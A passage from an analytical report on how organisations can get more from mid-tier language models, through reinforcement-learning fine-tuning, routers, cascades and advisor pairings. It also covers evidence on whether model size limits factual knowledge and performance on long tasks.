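| Legal Agent Benchmark, contracts | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8 | 74.0 |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3 | 55.5 |

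Tenet nearly doubled the all-pass rate on the main benchmark, which can happen with a small improvement on individual items. If a task had 50 independent items, raising the chance of meeting each from 95.6% to 96.8% would be enough. Real items are not independent. Kimi K2.6 met 86.3% of items in the Fireworks experiment and produced 11 perfect drafts in 100, when independence would imply almost none. Its failures must have been concentrated in the harder tasks.

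The average cost per task rose only from $5.62 to $5.92, because the reward favoured shorter work when quality was equal. The cost per perfect draft fell from about $52 to $30. But four in five drafts still contain at least one failure, and a lawyer has to read every draft to find the ones that do.

The comparison between Tenet and Kimi K3 isn't fully controlled. K3's score on the main benchmark came from Vals, an outside tester, while Harvey ran Tenet itself and gave it an extra tool for declaring a task finished. On APEX Agents, K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% when Harvey ran it in Harvey's own harness. The harness therefore accounts for 8.7 points of Tenet's 15.2-point gain over K3's original score, and training for the other 6.5. Mercor, which makes APEX Agents, also helped to build Harvey's training data, so the data and the test may share a style.

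Redline Bench provides better evidence that the training carried over, because a different company, Crosby, built it and Tenet ran in Crosby's own harness. Tenet's 6.2-point gain there suggests that it learned general habits of legal work, such as supporting its answers with citations and covering the necessary detail. It doesn't seem to have learned much more law, since its score on the hard questions in a test of professional reasoning rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which is within the margin of error.

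General models have already reached a similar level. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, September 2026) reports scores on Harvey's benchmark of 19.6% for Grok, 6.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores from different testers aren't strictly comparable, since harnesses and judges vary. But within SpaceXAI's table, Fable 5.1 clearly beats Grok on CursorBench and at command-line work, yet gets only about a third of Grok's score in law. General strength doesn't seem to determine performance on this benchmark, which is encouraging for a company that wants to train a weaker model for it.

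Harvey also trained models for narrower jobs, with larger gains. One job was reviewing a company's documents before a merger, where a single task can involve 80 million tokens of text. No standard agent met more than 43.8% of the rubric items. Harvey gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a harness that let it search the documents with code and hand parts of them to other agents. With the harness alone, the model scored 46.1%. Fine-tuning it on its own most thorough attempts raised the score to 60.1%, mainly because it learned to delegate more of the reading. A new harness may therefore help little until the model is trained to use it.

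Harvey trained GLM-5.2 inside the finished product to do a second job, extracting facts from up to 10,000 documents into a table. The trained model scored 3.6 points higher on answers and 12.1 points higher on citations than the strongest alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost. It also learned to leave a cell blank when a question didn't apply to the document.

### A small model that learned to use its tools

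Training in an environment can cost less than Tenet. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) describes a project with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to train Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, to answer financial questions by querying tables of company data. The trained model beat Qwen3-235B on Snorkel's expert-written financial tests, and each training run cost less than $500.

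According to Snorkel, the larger model could reason well enough but used its tools unreliably. It invented column names, ignored constraints and wrote queries that returned nonsense. Training fixed the same problem in the much smaller model, which learned to look at a table before querying it, check the data and try again after a failure.

The researchers compared training on questions about a single table, on a mixture of single-table and multi-table questions, and on single-table questions followed by harder ones. The model trained only on single-table questions did best, answering 66.3% of the internal test questions correctly, compared with 61.6% for the mixture and 64.8% for the sequence. The differences are small, but they suggest that an organisation could begin with simple, cheap tasks that a program can mark.

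The comparison somewhat overstates the small model's advantage. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, so by that measure it is about five times the small model's size rather than 60. It also had no training in this environment and was not a frontier model. The result shows that good tool habits can matter more than size on this kind of work, but with the same training, the larger model might have regained the lead.

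### Does the training add ability?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by making it succeed more consistently at tasks it already solves sometimes, or by enabling it to solve tasks it could never solve before. Comparing how often the model succeeds in one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in many attempts helps to distinguish the two.

Suppose a model solves each task in one half of its set on 20% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@50 is almost exactly 50%. If training raises that 20% success rate to 90%, pass@1 climbs to 45% while pass@50 stays at 50%. The model has become far more useful, but it has not learned to solve any new tasks. Pass@50 would have risen if it had.

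In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. Training had made the models favour solutions they could already produce, and some rarer solutions had disappeared. Distillation, by contrast, introduced new ways of reasoning.

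A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a group of eight will contain a success less than 1% of the time.

One reply is that an untrained model given many attempts can reach the right answer by accident. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a mathematics answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained model kept its lead even with many attempts. Their result depends on a language model's judgement of the reasoning, but the objection is a good one, because a lucky guess does not show that a model can solve the problem.

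Another reply is that the training in such studies was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. The model learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that its base model had failed at every attempt. It improved most where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the base model was already strong, performance over many attempts fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

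Composer 2 provides further evidence from a realistic job. Its average score and its best score among several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning, on held-out tasks and on CursorBench. Cursor's research team concludes that the model was learning to reach additional correct solutions, not just to choose more consistently among those it already had.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement allows. If training raises a model's chance of solving a task from 1% to 30%, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 8% to 94%, even though the model could sometimes solve the task before training. Ruling out this possibility would require a very large number of attempts by the untrained model, which takes a lot of compute on tasks with hundreds of steps. Composer 2's results do count against the stronger claim that reinforcement learning must narrow what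 a model can do.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues describe what reinforcement learning usually did to the models they tested, and *ProRL* shows that the limit they found isn't absolute. New ability seems to require long training, varied tasks, and problems hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. Cursor spent heavily on all three. An insurer with a few hundred practice claims should expect mostly better reliability rather than new ability.

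The insurer can estimate how much reliability training could add before paying for it. It could run the base model 50 times on each of a few dozen claims and have adjusters check a sample of the letters that pass the rubric. Claims that the model settles correctly in five or ten of the 50 attempts are well suited to reinforcement learning. If the model never settles a claim correctly, the insurer should first look for missing documents or instructions, and then try examples written by an adjuster or a stronger model.

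## Pairing a cheaper model with a stronger one

Even after training, a mid-tier model will fail at some tasks. An organisation can send only those tasks to a frontier model and leave the rest to the cheaper one, provided it can identify them without already knowing the right answers.

### Routers, cascades and advisors

A router picks a model before work starts. A simple one converts the request into an embedding, finds past requests with similar embeddings and chooses the model that did best on them. The insurer overpays if the router sends an easy claim to the frontier model, and if it sends a hard one to the cheap model, nothing later in the process corrects the mistake.

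In a cascade, the cheap model attempts every case, and the software passes a case to the stronger model when the first answer looks doubtful. Signs of doubt can be a low token probability, disagreement between repeated attempts, low confidence reported by the model, or a poor score from a checker. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) calls the rule for passing a case on the deferral rule. This rule can accept a wrong answer, which then goes out uncorrected, or reject a right one. Rejecting a right answer means paying for both models on the same case, and the stronger model may even replace that answer with a wrong one.

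With an advisor, the cheap model does the whole job but can call a stronger model for guidance. The advisor reads the work so far and returns a plan or a correction. Usually the cheap model controls when to call the advisor, so it may never do so if it doesn't detect its own mistake, and it may also fail to follow good advice.

FrugalGPT (2023) was an early cascade from small models to large ones, and RouteLLM (2024) trained a router on people's preferences between answers. Commercial routers existed by 2025, and *RouterArena* (2025) notes that GPT-5 had one built in.

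### The accounting for a cascade

If the cheap model costs *c* per case, the stronger one costs *d*, and the cascade passes on a share *r* of cases, the expected cost per case is

*c* + *rd*.

This is cheaper than using the stronger model for everything only if *r* is below 1 − *c*/*d*. If a Claude Sonnet 5.5 session costs 25 cents and a Claude Fable 5.2 session costs a dollar, *r* must be below 75%. If a paid checker reads every answer, its price is an additional cost.

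The accuracy of the cascade is

*a* + *r*(*b*ₑ − *a*ₑ),

where *a* is the cheap model's accuracy on all cases, and *a*ₑ and *b*ₑ are the two models' accuracies on the cases passed on. Passing a case on therefore helps only if the stronger model is more likely to get that particular case right.

Suppose the cheaper model judges 800 of 1,000 claims correctly. The stronger model gets 95% of those 800 and 75% of the other 200 right, for a total of 910. The table compares two ways of choosing 200 claims to pass to the stronger model.

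| | Good selector | Random selector |
|---|---|---|
| Claims passed on | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, claims the cheap model got wrong | 150 | 40 |
| Right answers among the 800 claims kept | 750 | 640 |
| Right answers among the 200 passed on | 160 | 182 |
| Total right answers | 910 | 822 |
| Total cost | $450 | $450 |

The good selector matches the stronger model's accuracy at 45% of its cost. The random selector costs the same but closes only 20% of the accuracy gap between the two models, which is the share of claims it passed to the stronger model. A perfect selector would reach 950 and beat the stronger model, because the cheaper model gets some claims right that the stronger one gets wrong.

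The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. According to *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent that has finished its work should hand over if its chance of being right is below

*q* − *γ*/*L*,

where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *γ* is the price of handing over and *L* is the cost of an error. With *q* at 91% and a price of $1, the threshold is 86% if an error costs $20 and 71% if it costs $5. Earlier in the task the threshold is higher, since handing over also saves the cheap model's remaining steps.

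### A cascade for marking students' work

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested cascades on 2,100 marking decisions at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. The models judged whether a student's explanation of a mathematics problem met a criterion, and three experts had marked each case. Each cheap model output a probability that its judgement was correct, and the cascade passed the case to a stronger model if that probability was below a threshold.

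The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The cascade costs are for 1,000 decisions, calculated by applying the formula above to Burleigh's prices.

| Models | Cheap alone | Cascade | Strong alone | Share passed on | Cascade cost | Strong model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 7% | $2.27 | $9.49 |
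| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 47% | $3.54 | $6.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 13% | $1.09 | $5.59 |

Burleigh concludes that whether a cascade works depends on the quality of the confidence figures. Given one right judgement and one wrong one, Haiku assigned higher confidence to the right one 86% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5.4 nano and 68% for Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values, which left few options for setting a threshold.

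The choice of cheap model mattered at least as much. Haiku on its own agreed with the experts more than the GPT cascade did, at less than half the cost. The Claude cascade looks best partly because Haiku alone was nearly as good as Opus, and the cascade closed only about half of the small gap between them.

The cases passed to the stronger models were hard for them too. Opus's agreement with the experts was 0.819 overall but only 0.471 on the decisions that Haiku was unsure about. An insurer will therefore overestimate the benefit of a cascade if it bases the estimate on the stronger model's average accuracy.

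The cheaper model can also decide whether to hand a task to the stronger one. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested this with a confidence threshold of 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the cheapest choice in 62.0% of cases by default, and in 78.8% when it was given the costs and could reason before deciding. Either change alone made little difference.

### Errors that a cascade can't see

A cascade's own records can make it look much more accurate than it is. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had OpenAI models check mathematics answers from open-weight Qwen2.5 models without seeing the solutions. As with software tests, the better model's mistakes were harder to catch. GPT-4o mini passed 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those from one with 14 billion parameters.

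Stronger checkers caught more wrong answers but saved less money. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 as the checker missed only about 5% of wrong answers. But it sent 46% of all answers to the stronger model when only 39% were wrong, and it had to read every answer first.

Rajput and colleagues also tried training the cheap model on the stronger model's corrections so that the cascade would need less help over time, but the cheap model got worse. The checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The researchers ran each experiment only once, with models that are now old, so the exact figures may not carry over. Newer models would have the same underlying problem, because a checker can't count the errors it misses. An insurer would therefore need adjusters to review a random sample of the accepted letters as well as the rejected ones.

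### Why routers perform alike

A router has less information than a cascade because it has to choose a model before any model has answered. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by an average of 0.22 points, and one of them simply looked up similar past requests. Even the best configurations scored 11 to 29 points below a perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if one exists.

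No real router could reach that standard. Some of the gap might reflect lucky answers, but 93% of it remained when the researchers judged each model by the majority of ten attempts on one benchmark. The gap seems to arise mainly because routers learn which models are best on average, which works on requests that most models can handle but not on those where only a few succeed. On the same benchmark, requests that at most three of the nine models got right made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap. More training data, larger encoders and further fine-tuning together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points.

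Commercial routers don't necessarily do better. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers with GPT-5, the best single model in its test. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, but OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7% below GPT-5. OpenRouter chose from its own list of models, so the comparison isn't exact. Several other methods, including FrugalGPT, also struggled to save money without losing accuracy.

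### Advisor products

Anthropic has sold an advisor service since April 2026. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* explains that when the cheaper Claude model signals for help, the company's servers send the whole history of the task to the stronger model, which acts as the advisor. The advisor can't use tools or write the final answer. If it is overloaded or unavailable, the cheaper model continues without advice.

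Consultations can be expensive because the stronger model has to read the session's history. If Fable 5.2 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,800, including its reasoning, the consultation costs 47 cents at list prices. That is almost twice as much as the whole 25-cent Sonnet session it is meant to improve, and two such consultations would make the pair more expensive than Fable alone. Consulting earlier is cheaper, at about 15 cents after 10,000 tokens.

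A stronger model's advice can also lower the total cost by preventing wasted steps. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than Sonnet alone, at 11.9% lower cost. Some of the difference in score or cost may come from other settings, because Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone and had Anthropic's recommended instructions only when it had an advisor. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, an Opus advisor raised Haiku 4.5's score from 19.7% to 41.2%.

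The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor reached about 92% of Fable's score on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost. The 92% doesn't measure how much of the gap between the two models the advisor closed. If Sonnet alone had reached 85% of Fable's score, for example, the advisor would have closed less than half of the gap.

Timing calls to the advisor was a problem even in Anthropic's own tests. Haiku 4.5 called the advisor too rarely on some tasks, and a reminder early in the task raised its success rate by about seven points. But on tasks where the model would normally have called the advisor much later, the same reminder coincided with a drop of three to four points, possibly because the advisor had too little information.

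### An independent comparison

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested all three arrangements with the same two models, Gemini 3 Flash as the cheap model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger one. The table shows results on 50 software repairs, averaged over three runs. The last column shows spending above the cheap model's cost, as a share of the extra cost of using the stronger model throughout.

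| Arrangement | Success (%) | Cost | Gap recovered | Share of extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 18.0 | $11.48 | 0% | 0% |
| RouteLLM (router) | 30.0 | $25.03 | 27% | 39% |
| FrugalGPT (cascade) | 31.3 | $22.61 | 30% | 32% |
| AutoMix (cascade) | 52.0 | $59.68 | 77% | 140% |
| Advisor, model decides when to ask | 29.3 | $15.77 | 26% | 12% |
| Advisor, random timing | 28.0 | $17.33 | 23% | 17% |
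| Advisor, fixed rules | 41.3 | $21.50 | 53% | 29% |
| Advisor, learned timing | 48.0 | $22.09 | 68% | 31% |
| Stronger model alone | 62.0 | $45.90 | 100% | 100% |

Sending tasks to the two models at random would recover the same share of the gap as it spends of the extra cost. Sowietzki and colleagues therefore judge each arrangement by its excess recovery:

excess recovery = gap recovered − share of extra cost.

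RouteLLM and both cascades score below zero on this measure, and AutoMix cost more than using the stronger model for everything. All the advisor arrangements shown score above zero.

A small controller called ARIA learns when the cheaper model should consult the stronger one. At each decision point, it records how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error and whether the cheaper model has already received advice. These combine into 24 possible situations. ARIA learns from practice runs which of them make a consultation worthwhile. Each run scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a small penalty for each consultation.

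Timing clearly matters, since consulting at random times scored 20 points lower than ARIA despite being almost as frequent. ARIA's lead over fixed rules, such as asking at the start, at the end and when stuck, is less certain. ARIA succeeded ten more times in 150 runs, and the two tied on a test of command-line work. With the cheap model's own software deciding when to consult, there were only 0.41 requests per task, and 77% of them came in the last third of the work.

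The model sometimes ignored advice even when it was better timed. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on software repairs. On customer service tasks, where the model rarely ignored advice, ARIA succeeded 93.3% of the time. The stronger model succeeded 98.3% of the time but cost almost three times as much.

### GLM 5.1 with Claude Opus 4.7 as its advisor

Fireworks AI and Harvey tested a stronger model as an advisor on the 100 legal tasks from their training experiment. GLM 5.1 did the work and could call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice at any point. It made an average of 0.83 calls per task, mostly while checking its work.

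| System | Tasks with every rubric item met | Total cost | Cost per fully successful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 | $10 |
| GLM 5.1 advised by Opus 4.7 | 18 | $368 | $20 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68 |

Fireworks presents the pair as better than Opus, but a lead of four tasks could easily be chance. The combined success rate is 16%, so the standard test for two proportions gives

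*z* = (0.18 − 0.14) / √(2 × 0.16 × 0.84 / 100) = 0.77.

If the two systems were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 44% of the time.

Both systems attempted the same tasks, so a paired test, which looks only at tasks where one succeeded and the other failed, is more suitable. Fireworks doesn't list those tasks, but the best case for the pair is that it completed everything Opus did and four more. Even then, if the two systems were equally good, the chance of all four tasks favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)^4, or 12.5%. Variation between runs could also explain a four-task lead. ZenML's *Hybrid Agent Architecture with Open-Source Workers and Frontier Advisors for Legal AI* (2026) puts the standard error between runs at about 2.5 tasks per system, or about 3.5 for the difference between them.

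If the true rates were 18% and 14%, an unpaired comparison would need about 1,300 tasks per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is slightly more than the benchmark contains.

The evidence for a cost difference is much stronger. Opus alone cost 2.6 times as much as the pair on the same tasks, a difference of $586. The experiment supports a large saving with no sign of lower quality, but the sample is too small to rule out a real decline.

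GLM alone was cheaper still, at about half the pair's cost per fully successful task. Adding the advisor cost $247, or $41 for each of the six additional successes. Whether that is good value depends on how much lawyer time a fully correct draft saves and whether the six-task gain is more than chance. The gain would be significant at the usual 5% level in a paired test only if the pair had completed every task that GLM completed alone.

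### Simpler ways to save

An organisation may not need two models. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason and check, and a stronger model at low effort can cost less than a weaker one at high effort. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort on CursorBench for a third of the cost. In a customer support test, Sonnet 5 at low effort scored ten points below Opus 5 on the tickets used for tuning. Adding the missing rules to Sonnet's prompt closed the gap, at one cent per ticket instead of 2.6 cents. The final check used only 14 new tickets, but the test is a reason to fix the cheaper model's instructions before paying for a second model.

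Switching models partway through a task also adds to the cost because, as Martin explains, the discount for stored text applies only while the same model is in use. Fable 5.2 charges $8 per million tokens for new input and 20 cents per million for stored input. If it took over a conversation of 50,000 tokens, reading that text would therefore cost 40 cents, compared with one cent if Fable had handled the conversation from the start.

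The roles can also be reversed. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a specially trained advisor gave an unchanged agent written guidance on each financial question. With the advisor, the agent scored higher than it did when run at high effort and cost 37% less per question, though it cost 23% more than the agent alone. An insurer could use this arrangement to give a proprietary model its adjusters' know-how without access to the model's parameters.

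### Continued dependence on frontier models

Pairing lets an organisation use a frontier model less, but it doesn't make the mid-tier model more capable. If the mid-tier model has reached the limit of its capacity, the stronger model compensates by doing the hardest part of the task. A pair's success is therefore little evidence that the mid-tier model lacked only data or software.

Fireworks describes Opus as a tool its system can call, not something the product depends on, and GLM can still produce a draft without it. But any improvement over GLM alone depends on access to Opus, and the provider can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. In the insurer's cascade, losing the stronger model would reduce accuracy from 91% to 80%. If the insurer used an advisor service that continues after a failed consultation, it might not notice the drop unless it monitored those failures.

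The organisation also gives up some of the control that an open-weight model offers. An advisor that receives the full history of a task also receives the client's confidential documents. Anthropic encrypts the advice from its newest Opus model, so customers can't read the guidance that shaped a decision, though an older Opus model still returns readable text. Training the cheaper model on the stronger one's answers is subject to the same contractual limits as any other distillation.

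The organisation could instead use a large open-weight model as the advisor and run it on servers it controls. That would remove the dependence on a frontier provider, but the advice would be only as good as the best model the organisation could download.

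## Whether model size sets a ceiling

An insurer that sends its hardest claims to a frontier model may hope to train its own smaller model to handle them eventually. That could work if the smaller model lacks only training data, but not if it is too small to learn how to handle those claims.

### The argument that data is the limit

In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Von Werra argues that models are good at tasks their training covered and fragile on new ones, so their uneven abilities reflect an uneven supply of data. Early models could write recipes and advertisements, which fill the web, but not working programs. Models learned to program after developers gathered the code, discussions and revision histories that programmers had published. Models improved at mathematics in a similar way, and developers collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematical data for Qwen2.5-Math,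 some of it synthetic.

Science has been harder, because published papers leave out most of the failed experiments and arguments behind a result. An insurer's files likewise contain the final letter but rarely the adjuster's reasons for believing one report over another.

Distillation is von Werra's best evidence. If training on text generated by R1 was enough to teach much smaller models to reason at length, their size can't have been what had stopped them.

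Newer small models also keep matching older large ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that the computation needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years. Minitron 4B, which set the new low, is a special case because Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left. The figure for Minitron seems to count only the retraining. Minitron shows that a small model can have this level of ability, although it gained that ability partly from a larger model.

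Von Werra accepts that better data and larger models both contributed to progress, but he doesn't measure how much each contributed. He also concedes that larger models learn more from the same data, which matters to an organisation with only a few hundred expert decisions to train on.

### The argument for a ceiling

A model's average loss falls in a regular way as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the pattern in 2022 with the formula

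*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that no model could avoid. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More data shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves *A* / *N*^*α* unchanged, so a model of a given size has a minimum loss that no amount of data can reduce. With *α* at about 0.34, as Hoffmann's team estimated, ten times as many parameters make that term 54% smaller. But the formula describes the prediction of general text, and settling claims requires only a small part of what that involves.

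In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for limits to models' scores on particular tests. They combined about 5,000 existing results for open-weight models with about 2,400 new ones. For each test, they plotted scores against the computation used to pretrain the underlying model. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile, which approximates the best score developers have achieved with a given amount of pretraining, and checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next.

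| Test | Attainable score at 10^24 operations (%) | Did the limit hold over time? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8 | Mostly |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 56.3 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9 | No, it rose |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5 | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | Yes |

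On four of the six tests, better training methods barely moved the limit. The clear exception was mathematics, where the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on MATH Level 5 by the latest period, up from 3% in the earliest. On MMLU-Pro, they could still reach only 52%. Models that had only been pretrained were already near the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. Post-training therefore seems to improve reasoning and instruction-following much more than knowledge.

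These limits reflect what developers have achieved so far, mostly while making general models. They can't show how well a model would do after training on one insurer's claims, because no developer in the sample was trying to build such a model.

Mertens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the frontier from a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The regression divides differences in MMLU-Pro scores among training computation, industry-wide technical progress, the developer's own methods and everything else. They attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to computation. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training computation as Llama 2 70B, and they estimate that this alone could account for the whole improvement in score.

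Computation is a weaker guide to performance below the frontier. It explained only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Even within one company, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times the computation to match those at the 90th. The frontier estimate also depends on outsiders' guesses about proprietary models, though Mertens and colleagues got similar results without them. They left out models trained to reason at length, for which skilful training may matter most.

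### Why computation is not the same as size

Neither study isolates the effect of size. Researchers usually estimate training computation as

*C* = 6*ND*,

so a developer can increase it with more parameters or more data. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Alibaba trained Qwen3-14B on about 36 trillion, or 3.0 × 10^24. The newer model has a fifth of the parameters but received 3.6 times the computation.

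When a small new model beats a large old one, that is good evidence that the old model's size wasn't the reason for its lower score, but it doesn't show that cheap adaptation can replace expensive original training. An insurer that downloads a finished model can't change its size or its pretraining, and even 10,000 claims of 5,000 tokens each would add only 50 million tokens to the 36 trillion used in pretraining.

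### Facts

Size has its clearest effect on factual knowledge. A model can work out a sum, but it has to store the year a particular museum opened. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts and estimated that a model can store about two bits per parameter, provided it sees each fact often enough. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) put the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

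At two bits per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters could store 3.5 gigabytes, which would easily hold one firm's policies and procedures. The limit matters for general knowledge, because everything in the pretraining data has to share the same space.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions ranging from common knowledge to obscure facts. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token.

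Li also found no clear improvement over time. Among 100 models with known release dates, scores at a given size rose by only 0.13 points per month, which is indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning per parameter, the gain would have been about 1.29 points per month. Li's choice of questions partly explains the link with size, because he dropped any that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. That filter doesn't obviously explain the lack of progress over time.

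How often a fact appears in the training data matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. For 16 models with known sizes, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of academic works on the topic. For a topic with 10,000 works, the predicted score is 0.12 for a model with eight billion parameters, 0.35 for one with 70 billion and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. The formula explains about 60% of the variation, so individual models can differ a lot from these predictions.

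The largest model that Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The formula implies that a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. Frontier models therefore face the same limit, though at a higher level, and increasing model size is a very expensive way to add knowledge of an obscure subject.

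A model may fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tried to distinguish these failures from cases where the model had never stored the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Frontier models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When the models reasoned first, that fell to 11% or 12%. Extra computation at inference time can therefore close some apparent gaps in knowledge.

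Retrieval lets a model look up knowledge instead of storing it in its weights. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that retrieval helps small models more than large ones. It helped a lot on tasks that depend on knowledge, but helped little or hurt performance on tasks that depend on reasoning.

A model must also be able to use what it retrieves. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with seven billion parameters was given the right passage for questions it couldn't answer unaided, but it gave the expected answer at most 14.6% of the time. Ordinary retrieval, which sometimes found the wrong passage, also made the model fail about half the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its overall score fell. The study tested older models and marked answers strictly. In *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026), however, small models with well-designed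 retrieval came close to larger ones on answers that cite sources, though they remained weaker on complex questions and in unfamiliar fields.

Most mid-tier models of December 2026 are far larger than seven billion parameters, so the storage limit should rarely stop one from handling claims when it has the policy and the file. The limit may matter when the model lacks the knowledge needed to identify what to look for. If a plumber's report mentions a cleaning chemical that corrodes copper, a model that has never learned this is unlikely to search for it.

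### Long tasks

A small difference in reliability can look like a large difference in ability once a task becomes long. If a model gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a model completes 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9%, it completes 90%. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

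By this calculation, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task half the time, while one with 99.9% accuracy can complete a 693-step task at the same rate. A short test would barely show the difference, even though the second model can handle tasks ten times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that larger models stay accurate for more steps, even when the task requires no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, and at every turn the model had to look up one word's number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models, which have four billion parameters each, got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of the totals right within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5%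 per step.

Size was only one cause. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the history, models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no less affected. Training models to reason before answering removed this effect, and deleting the earlier history reduced it, so both training and the harness can help.

One comparison used two DeepSeek models of the same size. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four additions in a single turn, while R1, which was trained to reason, completed over 100. These are 2025 models on an artificial task, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. The inexpensive GPT-4.1 mini also completed a million-step puzzle with voting on every move. Size alone therefore does not determine whether a model makes errors on long tasks, though a larger model may still need less help to avoid them.

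### Measuring task length in open and closed models

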